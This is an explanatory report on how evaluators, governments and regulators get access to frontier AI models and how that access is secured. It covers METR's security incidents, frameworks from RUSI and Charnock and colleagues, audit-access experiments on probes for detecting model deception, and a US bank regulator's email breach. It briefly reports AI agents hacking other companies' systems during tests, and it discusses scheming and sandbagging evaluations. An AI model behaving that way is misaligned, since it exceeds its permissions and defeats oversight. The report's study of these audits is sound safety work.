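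In February 2026 METR described how it protects such material. It sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted within METR, and puts the level at the start of the names of chat channels and documents. This mostly prevents accidental disclosure, because staff don't have to remember how secret something is and nobody can share a document outside METR without first marking it for that purpose.

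When a developer gives METR an unreleased model, staff refer to it by an invented animal codename such as "playful-panda", even in conversations where everyone knows which model it is. Someone who overhears them in a café or breaks into their chat then learns less. METR also lists easy ways to give information away by accident. Meeting titles can appear on the screens outside meeting rooms. Telling a caller that METR does not have access to some model lets the caller work out which models it does have. Staff could also reveal inside knowledge by betting in a public prediction market.

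METR relies on separating projects to protect against a dishonest colleague or a stolen account. Only the researchers evaluating a model can query it or see its answers, and each evaluation has its own secret copy of the testing code. A thief who takes over one researcher's account should get only that researcher's projects.

To make accounts harder to steal, METR's central login system accepts only FIDO2, a standard in which a device uses a stored secret cryptographic key to prove the user's identity to the genuine website. On a fake site, the user has no password to type in, and the device will not produce a valid answer for the wrong address. Most services also refuse logins from devices that METR has not approved.

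METR removes most permissions as soon as someone changes role or leaves, and periodically reviews the rest for any it missed. It also collects logs from most of its systems, looks for signs of stolen accounts or unusual data access, and escalates any alert not resolved within twelve hours.

A researcher who is authorized to see a model's secrets can remember and repeat them. METR trains new staff with mock interrogations so that they do not do this by accident, but the training would not stop someone who intended to leak. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) raises a related concern that evaluators who work for several developers can unintentionally carry know-how from one company to another, because an expert who has seen a good method cannot unlearn it.

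### Two attacks on METR

These precautions faced real attackers within weeks. In August METR (2026) described two incidents that it considered near-misses.

The first began in March with a researcher who had no access to sensitive material. The researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server with software written largely by AI. A flaw in that software silently disabled the login page, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An intruder found the server, took a key that gave METR free use of a developer's public models, and used about $600,000 worth of model access over three weeks.

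That is nearly $29,000 a day. METR did not notice because its tests use models heavily and often produce odd errors. The developer was not charging METR, so no bill arrived, and nobody could set a spending limit on that key. When METR noticed, it cut off the researcher's access, replaced the credentials on the server, wiped the laptop and told the developer. It then tightened its rules about keeping METR's credentials on outside machines and added spending alerts where it could.

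In early May, someone warned METR that hackers, apparently after money and possibly after frontier models, were targeting it. They were trying stolen passwords, sending deceptive messages to staff and using AI agents to look for security holes. METR shut down almost all its public services and cut its own staff off from sensitive data while it investigated. Around the same time, an independent security researcher reported a flaw in the public website where METR displays records of its tests, which could have let anyone who found it read unpublished results. The website's database should have held nothing sensitive, but someone had accidentally included output from private models. The attackers had briefly tried that part of the site, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw. METR had taken the faulty service down when it first heard of the attack, then restored it a few days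 later without noticing the flaw.

METR believes that the attackers got no sensitive information in either case. An outside security firm checked its work on the March incident, but the conclusion is METR's own. Separation between projects worked in March, because the stolen key gave access only to models that anyone could buy, but it failed in May because sensitive files were in a database meant for ordinary ones. Early in the year METR already had a SOC 2 Type I certificate, in which an auditor confirms that an organisation's security controls are suitably designed as of a given date, but this is a poor guide to what a researcher does on a personal server. METR has since hired a head of security and begun monitoring its keys for unusual use.

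Evaluators can also do damage when nobody attacks them. In August 2026 Meta admitted that its Muse Spark model had hacked into another company's systems during a security test. A spokesperson quoted in Willison (2026) blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", the independent firm running the test, which had left the model able to reach the internet. This is Meta's account, not Irregular's. Running the tests on the developer's computers would avoid relying on the evaluator's settings, but it would not fully solve the problem, since OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier disclosed similar incidents.

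### RUSI's risk matrix and three levels of access

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published by RUSI in May 2026, is meant to help developers decide what access to give evaluators. It gives each of seven kinds of risk a rough severity rating for each of six types of access, which range from querying a model to seeing its internals, its training data, the data used to test it, and the computers it runs on. The framework draws on three workshops in late 2025 and the views of 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and people from AI companies.

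The seven risks cover most of what has gone wrong so far:

| Risk in the RUSI matrix | What it means for a developer | A case from 2023–2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model theft | Someone copies the weights | LLaMA and miqu |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone builds an imitation from what the model reveals | Anthropic's accusation that Chinese companies distilled Claude |
| Model manipulation | Someone tampers with the model | |
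| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone gets past the safeguards | |
| Accidental exposure | Someone leaves material open by mistake | METR's test records in May 2026 |
| Credential compromise | Someone uses another person's login or key | METR's stolen key in March 2026 |
| Access persistence | Access outlasts the work it was for | |

The cases are this report's examples, not RUSI's. Hurel and colleagues count the weaponisation of a model as a possible result of these risks, not an eighth category. For each risk, they propose technical, procedural and contractual controls and assign responsibility to the developer, the evaluator or both.

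The ratings come from expert judgement because there are too few public incidents to base them on. The paper presents them as indicative and likely to be revised. Google's support is no reason to dismiss the work, but AI companies have an interest in how dangerous outside access looks. The framework covers only independent evaluators and researchers, not regulators and police, whose powers to demand access raise different problems.

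Charnock and colleagues approach the subject from the evaluator's side. They separate three things that people tend to lump together as "access": what the evaluator can do with the model, what the company says about it, and how long the evaluator has. They then define three access levels:

- **AL1** is black-box access to the model with minimal information about it, which might suit a minor update.
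- **AL2** is grey-box access with substantial information, for a release with much greater capabilities.
- **AL3** is white-box access with comprehensive information, for a step change in capability or when the decision to release depends on the result.

They believe these match the three standards in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. The code asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

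The levels are a useful shorthand for an agreement, but evaluators often get more of one of the three parts of access than of the others. METR's investigators at OpenAI had thousands of pages of a model's raw reasoning but could not ask the model any questions. An embedded evaluator at Anthropic might learn more than AL3 requires about how the company makes decisions while having no more control over the model than an ordinary researcher. For theft risk, access to the model matters far more than the other two parts, though Charnock and colleagues note that a company can offer some grey-box and white-box tools through an interface without giving evaluators the weights.

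### How much access an audit needs

Evaluators usually ask for more access than companies offer, and until recently there was little measurement to settle the disagreement. In late November, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to provide some in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They cite METR's visit to OpenAI as a sign that the question is still open even after a serious incident.

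They treat access as one of three resources an auditor can have, alongside data (the number of questions put to the model) and computing power, and measure how well an audit does with each combination. The auditor in the experiments is a probe, a small neural network trained to detect something about a larger model from whatever information the auditor has. At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only the model's output. Higher levels provide the probabilities behind the output, then the model's hidden layers (the stages of calculation between question and answer), starting with the one nearest the output and working backwards. The researchers ran each combination 64 times with different random starting points, and tried three audit tasks.

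In the first task, the probe had to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort cases into two categories, with varying degrees of bias. Deeper access cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while asking more questions cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense because this kind of bias is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and estimating an average more accurately takes more outputs.

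In the second task, the probe had to detect whether a cheating developer had returned the model's answer to a different question from the one asked. Its score is AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen dishonest case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With only the model's yes-or-no output, the probe scored about 0.50, however many questions it asked. On average, the score rose by 0.08 when the probe saw the number behind the answer, by 0.06 with the last hidden layer and by 0.05 with the first, which is closest to the original question. The middle layer added almost nothing. Together, these gains bring the score to only about 0.69, so even an auditor who could see everything often missed the swap.

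The third task used four real language models with openly published weights: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. The researchers took transcripts in which a user asks whether a statement is true and the model either answers honestly or follows a hidden instruction to deceive. The probe saw the question and the reply without the instruction, and had to tell lies from honest answers. Average scores were as follows, with the first cell worked out from the gain that Goyal and colleagues report for extra data:

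| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Access to one layer therefore raised the score slightly more than thirty times as much data did. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with the full set of transcripts. These figures are averages, and results differed between models. From the reply text alone, the score was 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, which also kept improving with deeper layers. An access rule that suits one model could be too strict or too lax for another.

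The probes did much worse on new kinds of lie. With all the data and every layer, they averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and only 0.67 on others, such as a model pretending not to know the answer to a dangerous question. When the models lied by changing the answer they give under neutral conditions, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance, and more access made them slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie rather than lying itself.

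This matters more for auditing than the 0.98 does. An auditor at a developer wants to catch deception that nobody has labelled yet, and a probe trained on staged lies may miss it however much access the developer grants. But the experiment does not show that deep access is useless. The probes were small and simple, and a skilled team might get more from the same layers. The researchers call their results a lower bound. The first two tasks used toy models, and the third used models well behind the frontier. They report evidence that a little internal access helps a good deal, that the benefit then tails off for some tasks, and that companies and auditors could sometimes trade one resource for another.

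### The case for going deeper

The strongest reason to give evaluators more than a chat window is that a model might behave well because it is under test. Apollo Research, a British evaluator, specialises in testing models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that their developer does not share. A model's answers alone are weak evidence, because a model that schemes well would give the same answers as one that does not scheme. Charnock and colleagues argue that seeing a model's written reasoning can help an evaluator tell a real lack of ability from deliberate underperformance. They also report that Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is little time for such a difficult question.

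Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that suggests the same thing. In a game, teams of auditors looked for a hidden objective that researchers had given a model. A team with the weights and the training data found it, while a team that could only ask the model questions did not. Because the successful team had both, the result does not show whether the weights or the training data made the difference.

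On 20 October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's assessment that misaligned behaviour by its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR used a private version of the report and a large amount of unpublished data to reach that view.

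In both reviews, the additional access was to documents and records, and METR would have learned no more from a copy of the weights. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat matter in addition to access, according to EconoTimes.

### A copy of the weights or a controlled interface

Evaluators rarely need a copy of the weights, even for tests that examine a model's internal activity. Goyal and colleagues compressed each hidden layer's activity during a reply to 256 numbers. For 3,000 transcripts, that comes to 768,000 numbers per layer, or about 1.5 megabytes at two bytes each. A two-terabyte weights file is more than a million times as large. A developer could run the model on its own servers, send the auditor those numbers and cap outgoing data at a rate that would make copying the weights impractically slow.

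Charnock and colleagues call this structured access, and it has drawbacks. Evaluators can infer some details of a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it returns. If the interface also lets them train the model further, they can learn things about its harmful abilities and safeguards that would help an attacker. Some newer privacy-protecting methods, such as secure hardware and cryptographic proofs, are still too slow or awkward for large computations. These problems involve secrets and misuse, and the developer can limit them by closing the account.

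One advantage of a copy over an interface is that the evaluator knows what is being tested. A dishonest developer could connect the interface to a safer model than the one it sells, or answer some questions from another source. The cheating-developer experiment simulated this, and the probe with access only to outputs could not detect it at all. Access to deeper internals makes faking harder, because the developer has to invent many layers of consistent activity instead of one answer. Employee-level access gives an evaluator other ways to check, so in this respect it can substitute for a copy and is much safer. An evaluator with a company laptop can read the code that connects the interface to the model, compare its logs with those of the public service and question the engineers who run it.

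Evaluators also want to repeat a test months later on the same model. Developers retire old versions, and the main model in the Hugging Face attack was unavailable at OpenAI within weeks. Giving METR a copy would have been a dangerous solution, because it would have put a model that had just helped break into another company on a non-profit's computers. OpenAI could instead have restored access for a few supervised days on its own machines, as it did with everything else it showed the investigators.

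An egress limit cannot protect the documents on which METR's reviews depended. For these, Charnock and colleagues recommend controls that other industries already use for sensitive files, such as temporary accounts that expire automatically, on-site reading rooms, and escorts for visitors. Telecoms and software companies have tried forms of on-site inspection, with mixed results that a later section describes. An escort is impractical for an evaluator with a permanent desk, so protection depends on limiting which files the evaluator's account can open and closing the account on the day the work ends.

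## What government testers and regulators may ask to see

A developer can give METR a temporary account or an escort because it decides whether METR comes in. It has less bargaining power with governments. American, British and European officials can already test frontier models, some by agreement and some by law, and three American proposals would change what officials or outside auditors can obtain. The published rules describe in some detail what these people may see, but contain much less about where the material is kept, how well the recipient must guard it and what happens when someone who has seen it changes jobs.

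### The Commerce Department's testing agreements

Most American testing goes through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. Five developers have signed agreements with it: OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. CAISI has renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

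Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from elsewhere in the government may take part in testing, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, gives regular feedback. The agreements also support testing in classified environments. NIST's announcement doesn't cover where the models are stored, how the government vets visiting evaluators or who closes their accounts.

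These accounts would be valuable to a thief. The Mythos group used a contractor's permission to reach a model that Anthropic was still monitoring for misuse. A government tester's login might give access to an equally capable model that no longer refuses anything, weeks before the companies whose software it could attack can prepare.

### The June order and its unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), added a second channel. President Trump signed it on 2 June, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The order gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for government access to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones are covered.

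The order gives the government up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. It is often described as a 30-day review before public release, but two groups of outsiders come before the public, first officials and then the partners. The order attaches conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider risk, the last of which is unusual for a document of this kind.

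The framework was supposed to spell out those conditions, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the administration finished it in early August and does not plan to publish it. What is known of its contents comes from people the White House briefed, who told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August that models under review would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them and limits on employees' access. Officials from various parts of the administration would review them. The White House encouraged companies to share versions close to release and excluded open models.

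That description sounds like the protections RAND recommends at SL3, but it leaves out whose environments these are. If they belong to the developer, officials are visitors on a guarded system, whereas if they belong to the government, a copy of the weights has to be moved. It is also unclear whether the limits apply to the government's employees, the developer's or both. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that the question of who reviews the models or has access to them was still unanswered. The framework remained unpublished in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed among the unknowns whether it rules out sharing models with foreign governments.

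Some secrecy is reasonable, since a list of security measures would help anyone trying to defeat them. But Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* makes a fair case that officials could keep the benchmarks classified and still publish a way for developers to know whether they are under review. Officials could likewise publish some security rules, such as that every reviewer's account expires on the thirtieth day, without helping a thief.

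How freely a developer can refuse is in dispute. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. But ten days after it, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, and on 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch on about 8 July. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a think tank opposed to the administration, calls the scheme "voluntary" in name only. Whether or not that is fair, a company that has just seen a rival temporarily lose its market is in a weak position to argue about where a test takes place.

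### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, also tests models before release by agreement with developers. In late 2024 it and CAISI's predecessor jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The institute is not a regulator, and no British statute requires developers to give it access. The government has published memoranda of understanding with some developers, but these are general statements of cooperation and contain no rules on storage or departing staff. Because testing is voluntary, the developer can also set the timetable, which was very short for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

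Article 92 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, the legal power to evaluate a general-purpose model. The Commission can do this if a developer's written answers are not enough to judge whether the developer is obeying the law, or if it needs to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole Union, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, and can ask for access through an API "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

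Article 92 of the EU AI Act mentions source code, the program that engineers write, but not weights. Its phrase "further appropriate technical means" is broad enough for the Commission to argue that it covers weights too. A request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons and set a deadline. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission can enforce these rules from 2 August 2026.

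Article 78 requires the authorities to ask only for data that is strictly necessary, protect it with "adequate and effective" cybersecurity measures and delete it as soon as they no longer need it. A developer could use the necessity rule to resist a demand for the weights. In the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, one hidden layer was nearly enough to catch familiar kinds of lie, so an auditor would struggle to show that it needed all the weights for that purpose. The security rule is weaker because "adequate" can't be tested in the way that SL3 roughly can.

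Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids officials to disclose companies' confidential information, even after their duties have ended. For an outside expert, the duty rests on Article 78 of the AI Act and the expert's contract. These duties give a court grounds to punish a former official who discloses information, but they don't prevent someone from using a login that stayed active after they left.

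### Three American proposals

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, would let the Energy Department request model weights. Developers of any system trained with more than 10^26 calculations would have to take part in a testing programme at the department. On request, they would have to provide the materials needed for it, which may include the code, the training data and "model weights or other adjustable parameters". Developers that refused would be fined at least $1 million a day and could not deploy the system until they complied.

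The same senators had asked Meta whether it considered hosting LLaMA itself, but their bill has no similar question for the Energy Department. The bill sets no standard for storing the weights, no limit on who may handle them, no deadline for returning or deleting them and no rule for staff who leave. The department has long experience of guarding nuclear secrets and might well write good rules, but the bill would not require it to. The programme would also arrange classified assessments by independent third parties where feasible, so some of the people who see the weights might not be officials.

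The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would keep the sensitive work at the developer. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July. It went to two House committees that day, according to LegiScan's record of the bill, H.R. 9925 (2026). The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and two kinds of private inspector. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would hire an auditor every year to check that it follows its own safety framework. One with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether the framework is good enough.

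The annual auditor and the licensed verifier would both be entitled to access the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for their work. A developer could forbid the auditor to copy, keep or remove material, restrict its note-taking and insist on review at the developer's premises. It could impose on the verifier only "reasonable" measures "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the verifier would have to describe any important limit on its access in its report. The verifier would probably see more than the auditor but could face fewer restrictions. A developer could still argue that requiring files to be read on site is a reasonable measure, and the access clauses don't entitle a verifier to take away a copy of the weights.

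A licence would not show whether the verifier can keep a secret. The bill's list of findings for granting one covers the applicant's independence from the AI industry and the quality of its plan for assessing risk, but not its computer security, though the Under Secretary could add that by regulation. Anthropic circulated a confidential draft in Congress, which Politico published in October, under which evaluators would need no licence, The Next Web reported. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, no official would screen evaluators for independence before they began work. On leaks, however, the two proposals are more alike than they look, because both would leave the developer to find out whether the evaluator's systems are safe.

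Officials themselves would mostly receive documents under the FRONTIER Act. A developer could redact trade secrets and security details before publishing a report, but would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. The bill is inconsistent about the annual audit, because another clause has the developer send officials the redacted version. Developers would also send summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, and would report a theft of weights within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. California's SB 53 is narrower, covering only incidents defined around death, injury and catastrophic risk. Goyal and colleagues point out that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not trigger mandatory reporting.

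The Under Secretary would have to limit these risk and incident reports to staff with a specific need to know, but state attorneys general could opt in to receive them too. If forty did so and three people in each office read the reports, that would add 120 readers. Using the first section's invented 0.5% yearly chance of compromise for each reader, the chance that at least one of them is compromised in a given year is 1 − 0.995^120, or about 45%. A report filed within 72 hours of a break-in may well describe a security hole that the developer is still repairing.

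The table compares the rules now in use with the two bills. "Not public" means the terms may exist but officials have not published them.

| Arrangement | What the developer hands over | Where it is held | Who may see it | Security the recipient must meet | When staff leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI agreements, voluntary | Models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Not public; testing can take place in classified environments | CAISI and evaluators from other agencies | Not public | Not public |
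| June 2026 order, voluntary | Covered models, up to 30 days before trusted partners get them | "High-security environments"; owner not public | Officials from several agencies | Confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider-risk terms; details not public | Not public |
| Britain's AI Security Institute, voluntary | Models before release | Not public | The institute's evaluators | Not public | Not public |
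| EU AI Act, Articles 78 and 92, law | Access by API or other technical means, including source code | Not specified | Commission staff and experts it appoints | "Adequate and effective" measures; deletion after use | Officials' duty of secrecy continues |
| FRONTIER Act, bill | Records, staff and systems to private inspectors; reports to officials | Annual audit can be confined to the developer's premises; reports go to the Commerce Department | Auditors, verifiers, subcontractors, officials with a need to know, states that opt in | The developer's rules for inspectors; "all necessary precautions" for risk and incident reports | No rule in the access clauses |
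| Hawley–Blumenthal, bill | Code, training data and weights on request | Provided to the Energy Secretary; place not specified | Not specified | None specified | None specified |

### Why governments want to look

The best argument for government testing is that only people with access to classified information can judge some dangers. A private evaluator can ask a model how to build a nuclear or biological weapon, but may need an official with the right clearance to tell whether the answer is correct or goes beyond what is already public. The same applies to hacking, where the NSA knows methods that a company's own testers have never seen. This is why CAISI's agreements and the Senate bill provide for classified testing.

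Early access also gives defenders time to act, because a criminal with a model like Mythos Preview could find the same security holes they do. The June order set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs. It also told the Homeland Security Department to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate. A few weeks' warning helps organisations like these most, because they lack large security teams.

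Governments can also help to protect the weights. In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed defence, energy and intelligence leaders to form partnerships with willing companies within 120 days. These could include sharing threat intelligence, helping to vet staff and strengthening data centre security. A company that wants to know whether a job applicant works for a foreign service has few other places to ask. A government tester can also be blunt without risking a contract with the developer. But governments have their own interests. The agencies that test models also want to use them, and the Center for American Progress fears that a president could use secret reviews to favour friendly companies.

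However, government access gathers the secrets of rival companies in one place. CAISI tests models from five developers, so someone who broke into its systems could learn about all five. A developer can examine METR's security and end the arrangement if that security is poor, but the developer has little say over an agency's mail server. In one case, described in the next section, hackers read a regulator's email for months.

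### Whether the weights ever leave

None of the published terms for testing gives officials a copy of the weights. Under CAISI's agreements, the British arrangements and Article 92, officials can test a model through an interface to servers run by the developer or its cloud provider. Of the proposals, only the Senate bill lists weights among the things to be handed over.

Classified work is the exception, because the most secret government networks are cut off from the internet and cannot send questions to a company's ordinary servers. A model can run on such a network only if its weights are stored there. Those weights may sit on the government's own computers, or on machines that a cloud company operates in a data centre cleared for secret work. In the second case, they have left the developer's ordinary systems but not the cloud company's.

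In a public example of the second kind, OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would work with Microsoft to deploy one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Researchers there and at two other national laboratories would use it. The plan meant putting a closed model's weights on a machine outside the company and its cloud provider. So weights do leave for classified use, but whether they also leave for classified testing is not public.

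The White House memorandum may also lead to more copies. It told intelligence and defence leaders to start exchanges of data and models, "accessible across multiple enclaves" (separately protected parts of a network), by early October. It does not specify whether several enclaves would query one copy or each would hold its own. It also orders a plan for high-security government computing facilities.

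Under the same memorandum, agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system on which the armed forces depend, or materially change it without the government's approval. This prevents a supplier from switching off a tool in the middle of an operation. But developers also switch a model off to stop a thief who is using it, so for these systems the power to cut off an intruder would have to pass to the government along with the model.

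Monitoring is also hard to share. When officials test a model on the developer's servers, the developer can log their questions and notice odd behaviour. But a question based on classified knowledge is itself secret, so officials will not want it in a company's log. Moving the test to a government machine protects the questions but exposes the weights. A cloud provider with cleared staff can hold both, but its employees must then be trusted too. Wherever officials work out of the developer's sight, the detailed access logs that Axios described may be the only record of misuse, and an official would have to read them to find it.

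## The hacked mailboxes of a United States bank regulator

For about 21 months, an intruder could read the email of senior officials at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the US Treasury bureau that supervises national banks. The mailboxes held confidential material from the banks the officials examined, and the banks had no say in how the agency protected it. Nobody has accused the officials of leaking anything.

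The OCC supervised 1,010 institutions in September 2025, according to its *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026). The 961 banks among them held $16.7 trillion, or 67% of all assets in American banks.

### What an examiner's mailbox holds

The OCC examines each bank in full every 12 to 18 months, including its computer security. Examiners ask for documents, which banks have often sent by email or uploaded to a website the regulator runs. In a June 2025 letter, four trade associations said bank staff had reported about 100 requests before an examination and another 75 to 100 during it (SIFMA, *Joint Trades Regulator Data Security Letter*, 2025).

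Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* that banks regularly give the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) descriptions of their cybersecurity and assessments of their vulnerabilities. Some of their sources said banks also share the contents of National Security Letters, secret government demands for records that can reveal who is under counterterrorism or counterespionage investigation. Bank officials feared that the intruder had seen some of this material, but the OCC had not yet told them what kinds of data it had lost.

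The intruder had access to about 103 mailboxes, which held roughly 150,000 emails. Murphy and Bleiberg (2025), in *Hackers spied on 100 U.S. bank regulators’ emails for over a year*, took these figures from two informed people and a draft letter to Congress. The mailboxes belonged to senior deputy comptrollers, supervisors of international banking and other staff. The OCC has about 2,070 examiners, so the intruder saw only part of the agency's correspondence. But the intrusion lasted longer than the longest normal gap between examinations, so nearly every bank was due at least one examination during it.

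### A login that belonged to no one

The intruder used a service account, a login meant for software that runs routine background tasks. The account had administrator-level privileges and could open other users' mailboxes, the OCC (2025) told bank chief executives in a letter on 14 April. A service account has no human owner who might notice a strange login. The OCC did not explain in the letter how the intruder took control of the account.

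On 11 February 2025 a Microsoft security team alerted the OCC to unusual activity between the account and OCC mailboxes. The logins came through a commercial service that hides a user's location. The OCC confirmed the next day that the activity was unauthorised and shut the account, but the intruder had been reading the mailboxes since about May 2023.

The OCC then took eight weeks to recognise how serious the breach was. In its first public notice, on 26 February, the OCC (2025) reported a "limited number" of affected accounts and "no indication of any impact to the financial sector". On 8 April it told Congress that the breach was a major incident involving highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition.

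The OCC hired two security firms, Mandiant and CrowdStrike, to investigate. The OCC said that both found no sign that the intruder had moved on to its other systems, and that Mandiant found no other compromised accounts in its Microsoft environment. These findings suggest that the damage was limited, but they do not explain why nobody noticed the intrusion for 21 months. In a press release (OCC, 2025), the agency's acting head, Rodney Hood, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" and promised accountability for "any missed internal findings", but he did not specify what staff had missed.

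A contractor ran the OCC's email system, and the agency said it had since tightened its supervision of that work. The safety of the banks' secrets had therefore depended on a company they had not hired and may never have heard of.

Formal assessments did not indicate a problem. The Treasury's inspector general rated the OCC's security programme at level 4 of 5 for the 2025 fiscal year, which included the last months of the intrusion. An outside firm also reported in April 2025 that it had found no advanced attackers on the agency's own network. That may well have been true, because the hacked mailboxes were on Microsoft's network.

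### The banks stop sending files

Some banks learned the extent of the breach from Bloomberg's reporting in April. JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon then stopped sharing information with the OCC electronically, according to Robertson and colleagues, who relied on unnamed sources. Banking Dive had its own source for JPMorgan's decision. Sagalow (2025), writing for S&P Global, cited other media reports that Bank of America had also stopped. Citigroup reportedly kept sending information electronically. It was under a consent order that subjected it to closer supervision than its rivals, so it had more to lose by annoying its regulator, though nobody has confirmed that this was the reason.

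Supervision continued because the OCC's examiners working inside the banks could still see what they needed there. The pause affected copies leaving the banks, which the intruder had been reading.

David Weber, a former OCC enforcement lawyer, told Bloomberg that the pause signalled "a fundamental breakdown of the examination authority of the OCC". Carleton Goss, another former OCC lawyer, told Sagalow that the banks' position was not crazy, since they owe confidentiality to other people too. The trade associations compared the pause to how a bank treats any hacked supplier, disconnecting until the supplier shows that it is safe. But banks have to answer their regulator and cannot replace it as they could a supplier. According to the associations, some examiners kept asking for sensitive files through the usual channels while their headquarters was still investigating.

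Banks reconnected gradually, and there is no public record of when each one did. The OCC commissioned Mandiant and CrowdStrike to check the file transfer system that many banks use and BankNet, the OCC's website for communicating with banks. It then gave banks independent assurances about some systems. In June the trade associations were still objecting to any attempt to make banks reconnect before they had met their own security rules.

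Ten months after the OCC commissioned those checks, an outside researcher found a flaw in BankNet. The OCC (2026) announced that he reported it on the evening of 25 February 2026, under a policy that invites such tests. The agency said it repaired the flaw the next day and suspended the nine affected systems, including the file transfer system. Staff spent a weekend reading months of logs. The OCC (2026) then reported that nobody except the researcher had got in and that no data had left, and it restored the service. The agency handled this much better than the email breach, but it depended on a well-meaning outsider finding the flaw before an attacker did.

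### New rules for sensitive files

The lasting change came on 16 July 2026, when the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC promised to collect less material from banks. Their *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* (2026) lets a bank mark material as highly sensitive, such as network diagrams, detailed results of penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) or plans for replacing its executives. Examiners will then consider reading it on site, viewing it on the bank's own systems or accepting a summary.

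The new approach has gaps. Examiners, not banks, decide whether material counts as highly sensitive, and they can still take a copy for their records if their superiors approve. The agencies also promised to tell banks of a breach within 72 hours, but that period starts only once the agency has reason to believe a breach has happened and has worked out which banks it affects. In April 2025, two months after closing the account, the OCC was still working out whose data the intruder had seen. Banks, by contrast, must report their own serious incidents to regulators within 36 hours of identifying them. The statement gives banks no rights enforceable in court.

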